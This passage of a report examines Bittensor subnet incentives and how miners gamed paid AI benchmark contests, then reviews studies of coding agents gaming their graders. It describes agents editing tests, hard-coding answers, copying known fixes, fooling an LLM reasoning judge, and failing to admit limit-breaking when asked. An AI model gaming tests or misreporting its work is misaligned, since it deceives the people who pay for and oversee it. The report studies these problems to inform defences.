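| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

At a correlation of 0.30, differences in performance account for at most 9% of the variation in miners' rewards, if the relationship is linear. Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. Stake was also highly concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and in over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could control a majority.

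A validator's "performance" here is how closely its scores match other validators' scores, and a miner's is a trust score that reflects how far validators agree about it. Neither directly measures the quality of work, so a subnet whose validators all gave high scores to the same useless model could perform very well. The data therefore show only that Bittensor's rewards followed stake more closely than they followed validators' agreement, not whether Bittensor rewarded useful work.

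The link between stake and reward is also less surprising for validators, because Bittensor deliberately gives those with more stake more influence. Miners' pay is supposed to depend on their scores. Their large stakes may be a result of high rewards instead of a cause, since miners who earn a lot can keep the tokens as stake. Lui and Sun's correlations can't show which explanation is right.

The study's period ends the day before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens among subnets, and ten months before the Gittensor formula of December 2025. Its figures describe the older network and do not measure payments for code specifically.

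### Weight copying

On Bittensor, validators give miners scores called weights. Validators earn more when their weights agree with those of other validators, and validators with more stake count for more in this comparison. A validator can exploit this by copying the others' weights, which can earn it rewards without testing the miners' work. This practice is known as weight copying.

Suppose that three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The stake-weighted median is 0.3, since the validators who gave 0.3 or less hold more than half the stake. Bittensor cuts the 0.9 to 0.3 and penalises the validator who gave it. This protects the network if that validator was helping a friend. But the validator would get the same penalty for noticing an improvement before the others, while one who copied the 0.3 would lose nothing.

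Miners' pay hardly changes if a few small validators copy others' scores, but if validators holding most of the stake do, miners keep receiving scores that nobody has checked recently. A miner whose work has become worse then stays well paid, while a better newcomer struggles to get noticed. Keeping scores secret for a while forces copiers to use old ones, but that hurts them only if the miners' ranking has changed in the meantime.

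Lui and Sun propose basing more of each validator's reward on agreement with the consensus, partly to discourage copying. This could instead encourage copying, which is one of the easiest ways to agree. Their correlations don't show how common copying is, since a diligent validator and a copier can both have excellent performance scores. The network would need an independent check to tell them apart, such as having validators score work of known quality.

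### What pull request datasets leave out

Large collections of pull requests written by coding agents are closer to the work that Gittensor pays for. In AIDev, a collection released in 2025, maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and the agents' changes were structurally simpler. AIDev records which agent produced each pull request, but not whether anyone was paying for it. The study of the amount of review that agents' pull requests need doesn't identify paid contributions either.

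Payment could change the comparison in either direction. A miner who needs an 80% merge rate may check an agent's code more carefully than an unpaid user would, or may choose trivial changes that are easy to accept. Acceptance rates are not enough to tell these cases apart or to show whether a project later had to remove the code.

Researchers could use existing records to compare how much paid and unpaid code survived a year after the merge. A list of miners' GitHub accounts from Gittensor's validators would let them identify the paid pull requests in a larger dataset.

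## Paid benchmark contests and how entrants gamed them

On some Bittensor subnets, miners compete to build the best AI agent for a task instead of sending pull requests to other people's projects. A miner submits the program that runs the agent, validators test it on a set of problems, and the highest scorer takes most of the emissions until another agent beats it. In one recent race on ORO, a typical subnet of this kind for shopping agents, the top agent received about 93% of the payout and the other surviving agents shared 7%, according to the subnet's *FAQ*.

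Software scores these contests, so they don't depend on unpaid maintainers. But miners can study the test, and Bittensor warns subnet creators about miners' "relentless tendency to optimize their scores". The gaming is usually done by code that a miner wrote, or had an AI tool write, before the test began, so the miner chose to game it, not the language model inside the agent.

### Shopping agents that didn't shop

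ORO's first benchmark was ShoppingBench, in which an agent receives a request, such as a waist bag for under $20 from a shop with at least 4.5 stars, searches a fixed catalogue and recommends a product. A recommendation succeeds only if it meets every condition on price, service, product variant and attributes (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026, *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*). The fixed catalogue makes the test repeatable, but it also lets a miner work out the answers to public problems in advance.

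Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* reports that, within weeks, agents that matched each request to a stored product number instead of shopping dominated the leaderboard. They scored over 90% and wrote only "Processing" where a shopping agent would have recorded its reasoning.

At first, miners left the answers in their code as plain text. Later, some disguised the product numbers with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every character by a fixed amount (with a shift of three, 4821 becomes 7154). Others put words from the known problems into their agents' lists and prompts to skew the results. Schilbe didn't blame the miners, because ORO had asked for the highest score when it meant to ask for the best shopping agent.

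ORO uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to check each submission for disguised product numbers, resubmitted files and text copied from the public problems. Miners kept finding ways around it. ORO's *Changelog* records that cheating agents in the fourth race scrambled and compressed their stored answers, and that ORO then blocked the compression tool they had used. ORO later began to ban miners' accounts automatically for storing answers.

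Strict checks also hinder honest miners. ORO's *Code Requirements* forbids tables of units or attribute names that an agent uses to filter products, even though a table for converting inches to centimetres would be useful to any shopping agent. ORO has loosened its checks several times because they rejected legitimate code. Schilbe expected cheats to have the advantage over detectors as long as the problems and the code were public.

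### A race on hidden problems

ORO therefore divided the contest into two stages. In the qualifying round, agents attempt public problems, which gives miners quick feedback. Agents that score well enough enter a daily race on hidden problems of the same kinds, but with different products and conditions. An agent with 30 stored answers can qualify easily, but those answers don't match the problems in the race.

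The qualifying threshold is a percentage of the previous winner's score. At 90%, a winning score of 60% sets the next threshold at 54%. ORO raised the percentage to 95% and then 97.5%, but went back to 90% because too many competitive agents were failing to qualify. The threshold keeps the race small and cheap to run, but it does little to stop cheats, because an agent that scores 90% from memory clears a 54% threshold more easily than an honest agent does.

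Schilbe's evidence for the new system comes from its first three races. Agents that did well in qualifying also did well on the hidden problems, ORO caught and removed some agents that relied on stored answers, and the threshold rose. These results are what a working hidden test should produce, but Schilbe gives no scores for individual agents. Removing the cheats also removed the agents whose scores would have fallen most between qualifying and the hidden problems, which makes the remaining scores look more consistent.

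The rising threshold is weaker evidence because it follows the winner's score, which depends partly on the problems drawn. If an agent solves 55% of such problems on average, its score on a random set of 30 has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so an increase of a few points over three races could be luck. ORO later doubled the race to 60 problems, which reduces the standard deviation to about six points, and began choosing the leader by average score over three races.

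Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence that the leading agents could shop. They tested several systems on 75 problems that they had kept out of the training data for ORO's small shopping model. The top miner's agent solved 77.3%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model that Anthropic has since replaced. Thirty memorised answers could not have produced that result. However, miners might have seen some of the problems in earlier races.

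The race problems were hidden only until their first use. Bansal and colleagues write that successive generations of agents answered the same problems, and ORO published the records of each race after it ended. A miner could therefore collect old race problems and store their answers too. ORO later made recently used problems much less likely to come up again, which makes such a collection less useful but still of some value.

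### Whether a reasoning judge can be fooled

ORO's other main defence was a language model that read the record of each agent's steps and judged whether the agent had really reasoned. ORO multiplied the agent's success rate by the judge's coefficient, which ranged from 0.3 to 1. An agent that solved 90% of the problems but received a coefficient of 0.3 would score 27%, while one that solved 50% and received a coefficient of 1 would score 50%. Schilbe expected the judge to catch any agent that got through the hidden test with stored answers.

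Scores also varied between judge models. ORO removed two of them after finding a bias of roughly 25 to 29 points, which had made an agent's rank depend on when its miner submitted it. A bias that large could put the agent with 50% above or below many of its rivals, regardless of how well it shopped. ORO used a single judge model for a time, then returned to rotating several.

An agent can also mislead a judge by choosing a product from a stored list and then having a language model write a convincing account of comparing prices. ORO responded by giving the judge a log of the calls the agent had made. The log reveals invented searches, but not whether a real search affected the choice, so an agent could still run a few searches and then recommend the product it had already picked.

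Bansal and colleagues examined one race winner's code in detail and found a less deceptive method. The agent was about 1,850 lines of Python that used fixed rules to direct every catalogue search. The language model only classified the request, scored possible matches and narrated the recommendation. Agents on ORO's leaderboard kept converging on this design because it scored better than letting the model choose the searches.

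This agent did search the catalogue and find suitable products, so it wasn't cheating in the way the earlier ones had. But the narration the judge read came from a part of the program that hadn't directed the search, so rewarding good narration didn't necessarily reward good reasoning. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a high coefficient shows only that the judge found the reasoning consistent with the recommendation.

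ORO cared how agents found products, even if shoppers might not, because it wanted records of language models making their own decisions so that it could train a smaller model on them. Miners' agents produced 12,000 to 27,000 records a day, but only a small minority showed a model deciding for itself. Bansal and colleagues plan to base part of the score on whether the model itself issues the search commands. A miner could get around this by having the Python code tell the model exactly which command to repeat.

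By late September 2026, ORO had replaced ShoppingBench with ORO Bench, which has seven kinds of shopping task. According to ORO's *Scoring*, a verifier program grades the agent's final order, and the formula has no reasoning coefficient. When an agent fails, the miner sees only a broad reason, because listing the individual checks would reveal how ORO builds its tasks. For a time, ORO also reviewed every qualifier's code before the race, partly by hand. It ended that review on 27 September and now relies on the checks at submission.

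### Ridges and the public coding problems

Ridges, another Bittensor subnet, held a contest that tested coding agents on SWE-bench, a public benchmark that gives an agent a real GitHub issue and checks its fix with the project's own tests. TokenRadar's *Ridges AI (SN62)* explains that the leading agent took the entire miners' reward until a better one appeared. RvCrypto, a supporter, wrote in *Subnet 62 Ridges* that the reward was up to $40,000 a day and that more than 300 new agents appeared each day.

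The reported scores rose quickly. TAO Daily's *Ridges (SN62) Has Achieved Open Source SOTA (State Of The Art)* gives these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Ridges' reported score |
|---|---|
| 9 August | 54.4% |
| 20 August | 60.6% |
| 5 September | 73.6% |

The September score covered all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. TAO Daily says the agents had no access to hints or the internet, and that anyone could repeat the test for less than $5. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a repeat, so the scores are still self-reported by Ridges.

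Other announcements are harder to interpret. The score in TAO Daily's *Ridges AI Achieves 80.3% on SWE-Bench, Outpacing Industry Giants* can't come from a single run on the 500 problems, because 80.3% of 500 is 401.5. It may be an average of several runs or a result on a different set. RvCrypto gives a higher score of 86.4%.

The 100% in TAO Daily's *Ridges Announces Breakthrough in SWE-Bench Problems, Solving 100% of Tested Tasks* means that Ridges' agents had collectively solved all 50 selected problems. Fifty agents that each solved a different problem would also reach 100%, so the figure is little indication of how good any one agent was.

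Some miners gamed the benchmark. According to TAO Daily's *Ridges AI Raises the Bar with Ridges v5*, Ridges' staff read agents' code by hand and banned those they caught cheating, but this approach didn't scale and went against the network's principle of letting anyone take part without permission. The article doesn't specify how many agents Ridges banned or what they had done. Entrants could study every SWE-bench problem and its published solution, a risk that also led SWE-bench (2025) to check for submissions that matched the reference solutions. We therefore can't tell from Ridges' scores whether agents became more capable in general or just adapted more closely to the test.

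Ridges then added Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages. An agent tuned only to fix Python bugs would no longer win, but the Polyglot exercises are public too. TAO Daily's *Ridges AI Sets a New Standard for Open-Source Coding Agents* reports that the leading agent scored about 96% on Python with the "test patch" and about 84% without it. A test patch normally contains the tests that check a solution. If the agent could read them, part of its higher score may come from code written to fit those tests.

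In early 2026, Ridges planned to move away from fixed public problems. TAO Daily's *Ridges x Subnet Summer* describes a plan to collect successful pull requests from real projects, sort them by difficulty and turn them into new problems. Miners couldn't prepare for a problem that didn't exist when they submitted their agents. But the solutions would already be on GitHub, so Ridges would have to use each problem soon and keep the agents off the internet.

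The team also wanted to check code style, apply the usual pull request checks and count the cost of running each agent. Until then, agents had generous time limits and were judged mainly on their benchmark results, but paying customers would judge them differently. Ridges opened a beta of its product in March 2026. TAO Daily's *Ridgeline Beta Lauches* describes agents that take a GitHub issue, write a fix and test it without human supervision.

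One team member suggested using these agents to earn rewards on networks that pay for merged pull requests. Maintainers would then have to deal with any weakness the benchmark had missed. Ridges' main code repository was still public in August 2026, but that doesn't show whether the contest was still paying miners.

### Copies and the margin for taking the lead

Ridges published its miners' code so that they could build on one another's work. But miners could also copy the leader's code, make a trivial change and hope for a slightly better score, which TokenRadar calls a "copy-and-nudge" takeover. IQ.wiki's *Milestones* reports that after a coordinated spam attack in September 2025, Ridges released an agent's code only once it had been successfully evaluated.

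Victor, a writer for TAO Daily, reported that Ridges also began requiring challengers to beat the leader by a set percentage. According to RvCrypto, this margin shrank over time so that no agent could keep the rewards forever.

A margin works poorly if miners can try as often as they like. Suppose the leader's results are consistent except on ten problems, each of which it has an even chance of solving, and it solved five of them when it took the lead. An exact copy has a 38% chance of beating that score and a 5.5% chance of beating it by at least three problems. But if somebody submits twenty copies, there is a 68% chance that at least one will clear the three-problem margin, even though none is better than the leader. With $40,000 a day at stake, twenty attempts would be worth making.

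ORO combines its margin with limits on repeated attempts. A miner's account can submit one agent every 18 hours, and only one of its agents can enter each race. ORO also averages results over three races, which reduces the effect of a lucky one. It scores any race a new agent missed at that race's field baseline, so a miner can't erase a bad record without a drawback by submitting a new version.

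These limits apply to accounts, and one person can have several. ORO therefore forbids entering the same agent through more than one account and compares the structure of submitted programs. The comparison ignores functions that never run, because a miner could otherwise pad a copy with unused code to make it look original. ORO also rejects agents that reuse a substantial part of another account's unpublished code or prompts, even if a group of miners shares them privately.

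The size of the margin is a compromise between stopping copies and letting real improvements through. ORO at first required a challenger to gain 20% of the points that the leader had missed. A challenger needed four more points to beat a leader with 80%, but twelve more to beat a leader with 40%, so leaders were harder to replace when the problems were hard. ORO halved the requirement and later replaced it with a fixed margin worth about one problem.

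ORO's margin also shrinks over time. Under the original rule it halved every three and a half days, so a challenger with 82% would have had to wait that long to replace a leader with 80%. The delay discourages miners from releasing very small improvements, but a leader with a much better agent can still hold it back until a rival comes close and keep collecting the reward in the meantime.

### Kata's secret rounds

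Kata, the Gittensor project that merges an agent only if it beats the current leader, is meant to produce the strongest agent for Bitsec, another Bittensor subnet. These agents look for serious security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

Each contributor may have one open entry, and every entrant in a round gets the same problems, which the software chooses using a secret seed. The agents run in an isolated sandbox with no internet access and all use the same fixed language model, so a contributor can't win by paying for a more powerful model or having the agent look up answers online.

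Kata ranks the agents by detection score and breaks ties first by the most real flaws found, then by the fewest false alarms. It closes losing entries, but a runner-up that also beat the old leader can try again in the next round.

The secret seed hides which problems Kata will choose, but this helps only if miners don't already know the whole pool. If each round drew 20 problems from a public pool of 100, an agent with all 100 answers would do well whatever the seed. Kata seems to take this risk seriously, since it bans contributors from storing findings about known projects. Its automatic screening has to enforce the ban, as ORO's did.

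Kata has no minimum margin, so an entry can take the lead with one fewer false alarm. The software also reuses the leader's stored result for a given set of problems instead of running the leader again. If results vary from run to run, a copy of a leader that had an unlucky run has a good chance of beating the stored result.

### When two small gains pay more than a large one

A label sets a winning entry's reward. The label depends on how many real flaws the agent found (true positives) and how much the entry improved on the previous leader. An entry needs to meet only one of a tier's conditions, and it receives the highest tier it qualifies for.

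| Tier | True positives | Or gain in true positives | Or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any winner below the other tiers | | |
| Medium | At least 3 | At least 2 | A gain of 15% |
| Large | At least 5 | At least 4 | A detection score of 60% |
| Extra-large | At least 8 | At least 6 | A detection score of 85% |

Suppose a miner has built an agent that finds four more flaws than the leader. The miner can submit it at once, or submit a version that finds only two more and save the rest for a later round. The next table shows the labels for each choice, assuming the two rounds are equally difficult and the score conditions don't lift an entry into a higher tier.

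| Leader's true positives | One gain of four | Two gains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Large | Medium, then medium |
| 1 or 2 | Large | Medium, then large |
| 3 | Large | Large, then large |
| 4 or 5 | Extra-large | Large, then extra-large |
| 6 or more | Extra-large | Extra-large, then extra-large |

When the leader has found at least one flaw, the second small gain earns the same label as the single large gain would have, and the first one is a bonus. When the leader has found none, the result depends on how much the labels are worth. Let *m* be the multiplier for a medium reward and *ℓ* the multiplier for a large one. Kata publishes the thresholds in its README but not the multipliers. If each entry otherwise earns the same base score, splitting the improvement pays more when

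$$2m > \ell$$

If the multiplier is 2 for a medium reward and 3 for a large one, for example, two medium rewards add up to 4, compared with 3 for one large reward. If the large multiplier is 5 instead, the miner earns more by submitting everything at once.

Time decay doesn't remove the advantage of splitting a gain, because each winning entry starts at full value and decays on its own schedule. Under Gittensor's default settings from May 2026, an entry loses half its value in ten days. Suppose the multiplier is 2 for a small gain and 3 for a large one. After ten days, a single large gain is worth 1.5. If a miner instead submits half the gain on the first day and the other half ten days later, the first entry is then worth 1 and the second 2, for a total of 3. According to Kata's README, a new leader can earn more than an older one even if the improvement is small.

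The main risk in waiting is that a rival takes the lead in the meantime. If the miner wins the first round and then has a probability *q* of winning with the second half, splitting the improvement pays more on average when

$$m + qm > \ell$$

With multipliers of 2 and 3, *q* must be above 50%. Holding back also makes the first entry weaker, so in a crowded round the miner might not win at all.

The incentive is strongest once the leader finds eight flaws. From then on, any winner that finds at least eight earns an extra-large reward, even if it beats the leader by only one flaw or matches the leader's count with fewer false alarms. A miner who has discovered four more flaws could release them one at a time and collect four extra-large rewards. The thresholds make this profitable, but that isn't evidence that anyone has done it. Kata could reduce the temptation by basing the tiers only on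 the gain over the previous leader, and by making a gain of four worth at least twice as much as a gain of two.

### Leaks, collusion and tests of the wrong thing

Hidden tests work well against stored answers, as long as the problems are new and differ enough from the public ones. A reworded problem can have the same answer as the original, so Bansal and colleagues kept variants of each problem, including those with reordered conditions, together in either the training set or the test set.

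The problems also have to stay secret until the agents have run. ORO's validators download the hidden tasks to run the race, so a dishonest validator could pass them to a miner. ORO limits the damage by closing entries before the race starts. Its rules also forbid agents from changing their behaviour based on the time of day, including switching on a separate program when the race begins. Otherwise a miner could qualify with one agent and race with what is effectively another.

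In Macrocosmos's contest for fine-tuned models, validators choose some of the test data using a code from a recent block on the Bittensor blockchain. Nobody knows the code in advance, so a validator can't leak that choice early. Validators also wait before testing new entries, so a miner can't see the code and then tailor a model to it. Miners can still prepare for the kinds of problems that the method tends to produce.

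A hidden test can't detect copying, since a copy of a good agent does as well on new problems as the original. It also can't stop a validator from reporting a false score for a friend. ORO averages the results of several validators, so if one of three added 30 points, the agent's score would rise by 10. ORO's *Architecture* describes sealed receipts for each task, which prevent an agent from reporting its own reward. ORO also publishes each validator's scores so that others can spot an outlier. Validators who colluded to add the same amount would be harder to notice.

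Even without cheating, a test on new problems may reward the wrong thing. Kata puts detection ahead of precision, the share of an agent's reports that are correct. Unless the detection score already penalises false alarms, an agent that reports 100 flaws, five of them real, would beat one that reports four, all of them real. The contest software can easily sort through the 95 false reports, but a developer who used the winning agent would have to read them.

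## Controlled tests of whether coding agents game their graders

Unlike the miners who knowingly stored answers for ORO's shopping contest, a person who gives a bounty to a coding agent and submits whatever passes the tests might not know whether the agent did the work. Researchers have measured how often agents game tests when nobody asks them to. The rates range from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task, the instructions and what the researchers counted as gaming.

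### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered two existing coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, while one test requires it to return false for 7. Agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by disobeying these instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it gamed the tests.

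OpenAI's GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, gamed 76% of the tasks based on real GitHub issues when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected value, it gamed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

Hiding the tests cut gaming to almost nothing, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that detected them. An open source project can't easily hide its published tests from contributors, but it can restore its own copies of the test files before running them on a pull request.

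Some agents cheated less when they could flag a task for human attention and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A network that pays only for merges pays nothing for a report that a task is impossible, so a contributor has little reason to let an agent give up.

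Letting agents see which tests had failed and try again raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but also raised the gaming rate from 33% to 38%. Rerunning an agent until the tests pass creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent solves a hard issue honestly in 20% of attempts, games the tests in 10% and fails in the rest. The first passing result will be gamed a third of the time.

### Agents that look for the solution

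Many coding benchmarks consist of old issues that were already fixed, so an agent can pass by finding the fix. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each task three times. Gui had removed the fixes and cut off internet access, so the models could not find them. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. The only two tasks on which no model searched were correcting an email address and adding a file-type label, both trivial.

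The models differed widely in how often they went looking for a solution. On the ten tasks from the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on nine and Kimi K2.7 Code on one. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on only one of the full set of 20 tasks, the same one as Kimi. That task was a repair to a build system, and Gui considers checking the installed software to be ordinary work there. Some of the other searches may also have been innocent, because Gui's most severe category includes listing the source code on the machine, which an engineer might do to understand an unfamiliar system.

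Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem, but another test of the same model suggests otherwise. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had an AI model review 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on the public benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution. Both results may be right, because only Cursor's agents could reach the solutions. Gui's agents also could not edit anything, only read the code and propose a change.

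Superconductor, which sells coding tools, found a lower rate on its own code. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran audited 339 runs in which agents tried to reproduce ten pull requests the company had already merged. The agents received a description of each change but not the original code. They retrieved the original solution in 49 runs (14%), reusing it directly in 32 and relying on it while writing their own version in the other 17.

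Grok 4.5 accounts for much of that total. It retrieved the solution in 20 of its 30 runs, while all the other models together did so in 29 of 309, or 9%. After Superconductor removed the solutions and repeated the runs, the highest-ranked version of Grok 4.5 fell from first place to eighth. Superconductor offers to build such benchmarks, so it benefits if customers distrust public ones, though the audit also shows that its own benchmark had leaked.

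Retrieving a solution is not always dishonest. An engineer would usually be right to reuse a feature that a colleague had already written, and one agent in the audit gave this as its reason for doing so. But on a network that pays for merges, an agent might find and copy a rival's open pull request for the same issue, and the person who submitted the code could then earn a reward without knowing it was copied.

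Benchmark organisers can also check submitted answers for copies of the reference solutions. In November 2025, the SWE-bench team compared the submissions on its leaderboards with the reference solutions, ignoring code comments. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of the answers in a submission, or about 34 out of 500, contained an exact copy of the reference solution. Apart from one outlier, no submission exceeded 13%.

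The outlier, Honeycomb, had a match rate of 78.7%, but its developers had apparently uploaded the wrong file, with 2,236 answers instead of 500. Among the 500 that counted, only 16 matched. SWE-bench planned to ask for an explanation whenever a submission's match rate exceeded 20%. Many small fixes have one obvious form, so an agent can match without cheating. The check would also miss an agent that found the solution and reworded it. In Superconductor's audit, about a third of the agents that retrieved a solution did not copy it directly.

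A model's measured ability can depend greatly on how gamed runs are scored. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider either figure a robust measurement.

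### Shortcuts to a higher score

Some contests pay for the model with the best score, as OpenRoboto does for robots. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in a similar situation by asking them to build models that predict values from a table of data. The agents tried to raise their score on a public test set, and the researchers then checked each model on hidden data.

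In one task, the same devices appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a device's past average instead of learning a pattern that applied to all devices. This raised the public score but was useless for new devices. Across the three kinds of task, AI judges classed 57.1% of the final solutions as gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

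In half of the runs, the instructions asked only for a better public score, so it is debatable whether the agents that delivered one cheated. A contest that paid for public scores would still have bought the same useless models, and almost all of the solutions classed as gaming did worse on the hidden data.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests to study larger programs. Agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many of the programs failed hidden ones. Among the worst runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

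One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test programs and looked up the answers. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming, but ordinary bugs would also produce one. A weak programmer who tries to build a working database may write parts that don't fit together. The stronger models' smaller gaps may therefore be due more to better programming than to less gaming.

### What instructions change

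Contributors can reduce gaming by telling agents not to take shortcuts. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on two benchmarks and found that they attempted shortcuts in 55% to 91% of runs under ordinary instructions. Adding a paragraph that told agents to write their own solution using only the project provided lowered the rate to between 1% and 14%. Cutting off the internet without adding the paragraph made little difference to the number of attempts.

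The same three models judged these runs, but in a check on one model's runs they agreed with human reviewers about attempts 87.8% of the time. Unlike Gui, Ludwig and colleagues also counted code that an agent reconstructed from memory of its training.

The table shows how stricter instructions changed the rate of gaming, or attempted gaming, for some of the models in three of the studies. The rates measure different things, so they are comparable only within each row.

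| Test | Model | Looser instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles with contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| GitHub issues with contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Old GitHub issues in nine languages (Ludwig and colleagues) | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 90.1% | 13.8% |
| Newly written coding tasks (Ludwig and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.1% | 8.0% |
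| Prediction from tables of data (Prasad and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| The same | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |

Instructions reduced gaming much more in some tests than in others, and the difference is hard to explain. GPT-5 almost stopped gaming the puzzles, although it had no honest way to pass them. The agents in BaitBench had honest alternatives, and the stricter prompt warned them about specific shortcuts, but their average gaming rate fell by only about six points.

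Short, general warnings may do less. Rogero reports the results of a 2025 METR experiment in which an agent gamed a task 80% of the time, both under the original prompt and when told not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the prompt said not to "reward hack", and 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer probably intended. If METR ran each prompt 20 times, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the 95% rate is weak evidence that the last instruction backfired.

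Honest work can also lower a score. In Ludwig and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8 Flash Next solved 89.6% of the older issues under ordinary instructions, but 76.9% when told to write its own solutions. A contributor paid by score would lose money by adding that instruction, and the network would not detect whether the prompt included it. The instruction changed scores much less on the newer tasks, where shortcuts rarely succeeded.

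Training probably explains part of the tendency to game. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding them when tests pass, which also reinforces any shortcut that passes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that training models to reason with this kind of reward substantially increased gaming. Every model tested gamed in most of the eight settings. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained models to have a principled character, then trained them on coding tasks with exploitable graders. The models still learned to game.

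Some tests find much less gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports gaming rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models. Making the test environment harder to exploit cut the rate by 87.7%.

### Whether an agent will admit it

Asking an agent whether it took a shortcut is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models security tasks with clear limits on what they could do. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested broke the limits at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the institute asked models about this afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

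A full log of the agent's work can be more useful than its answer for detecting gaming. In BaitBench, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned their own method during the runs that both judges classed as gaming. But AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of gaming on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the tasks from GitHub issues.

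A contributor who reads only the agent's final summary could therefore pass on gamed work in good faith. The miner who sent the sbt project a log from a script that never ran sbt may have done this. Maintainers are even less able to detect gaming, because they normally see neither the agent's log nor its instructions.

### When the tests are wrong

Benchmark scores can mislead for reasons other than gaming. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks reuse the tests that a project's developers wrote for the original fix. As OpenAI explained when it introduced SWE-bench Verified, some of these tests fail before the fix and pass after it, while others pass both times and check that nothing else has broken. The developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not every correct way of making it.

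Suppose the task in an issue is to make an online shop's software reject negative prices. If the test checks for the exact error message "price must not be negative", which isn't in the issue, a correct solution with a different message fails. An agent that has seen the original fix can copy the message and pass. If the test tries only a price of −5, an agent can pass with code that rejects −5 but accepts −6.

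OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro have serious faults such as these. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used for Ridges' headline scores.

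The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so these models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This does not prove that they gamed those tasks. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was a test that checked too little, which could explain most of the score above 70%. Models may also have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix from their training.

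In a paid contest, honest entrants lose money because of faulty tests. If two agents are equally good but one has seen the original fixes, that agent will also pass the tests that require unstated details, and it will win the whole reward if the contest pays only the leader.

### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

In a study published in March, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, to review 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers.

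To make that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The models' acceptance rates were about 35 percentage points below their benchmark scores before the adjustment and about 24 points below after it.

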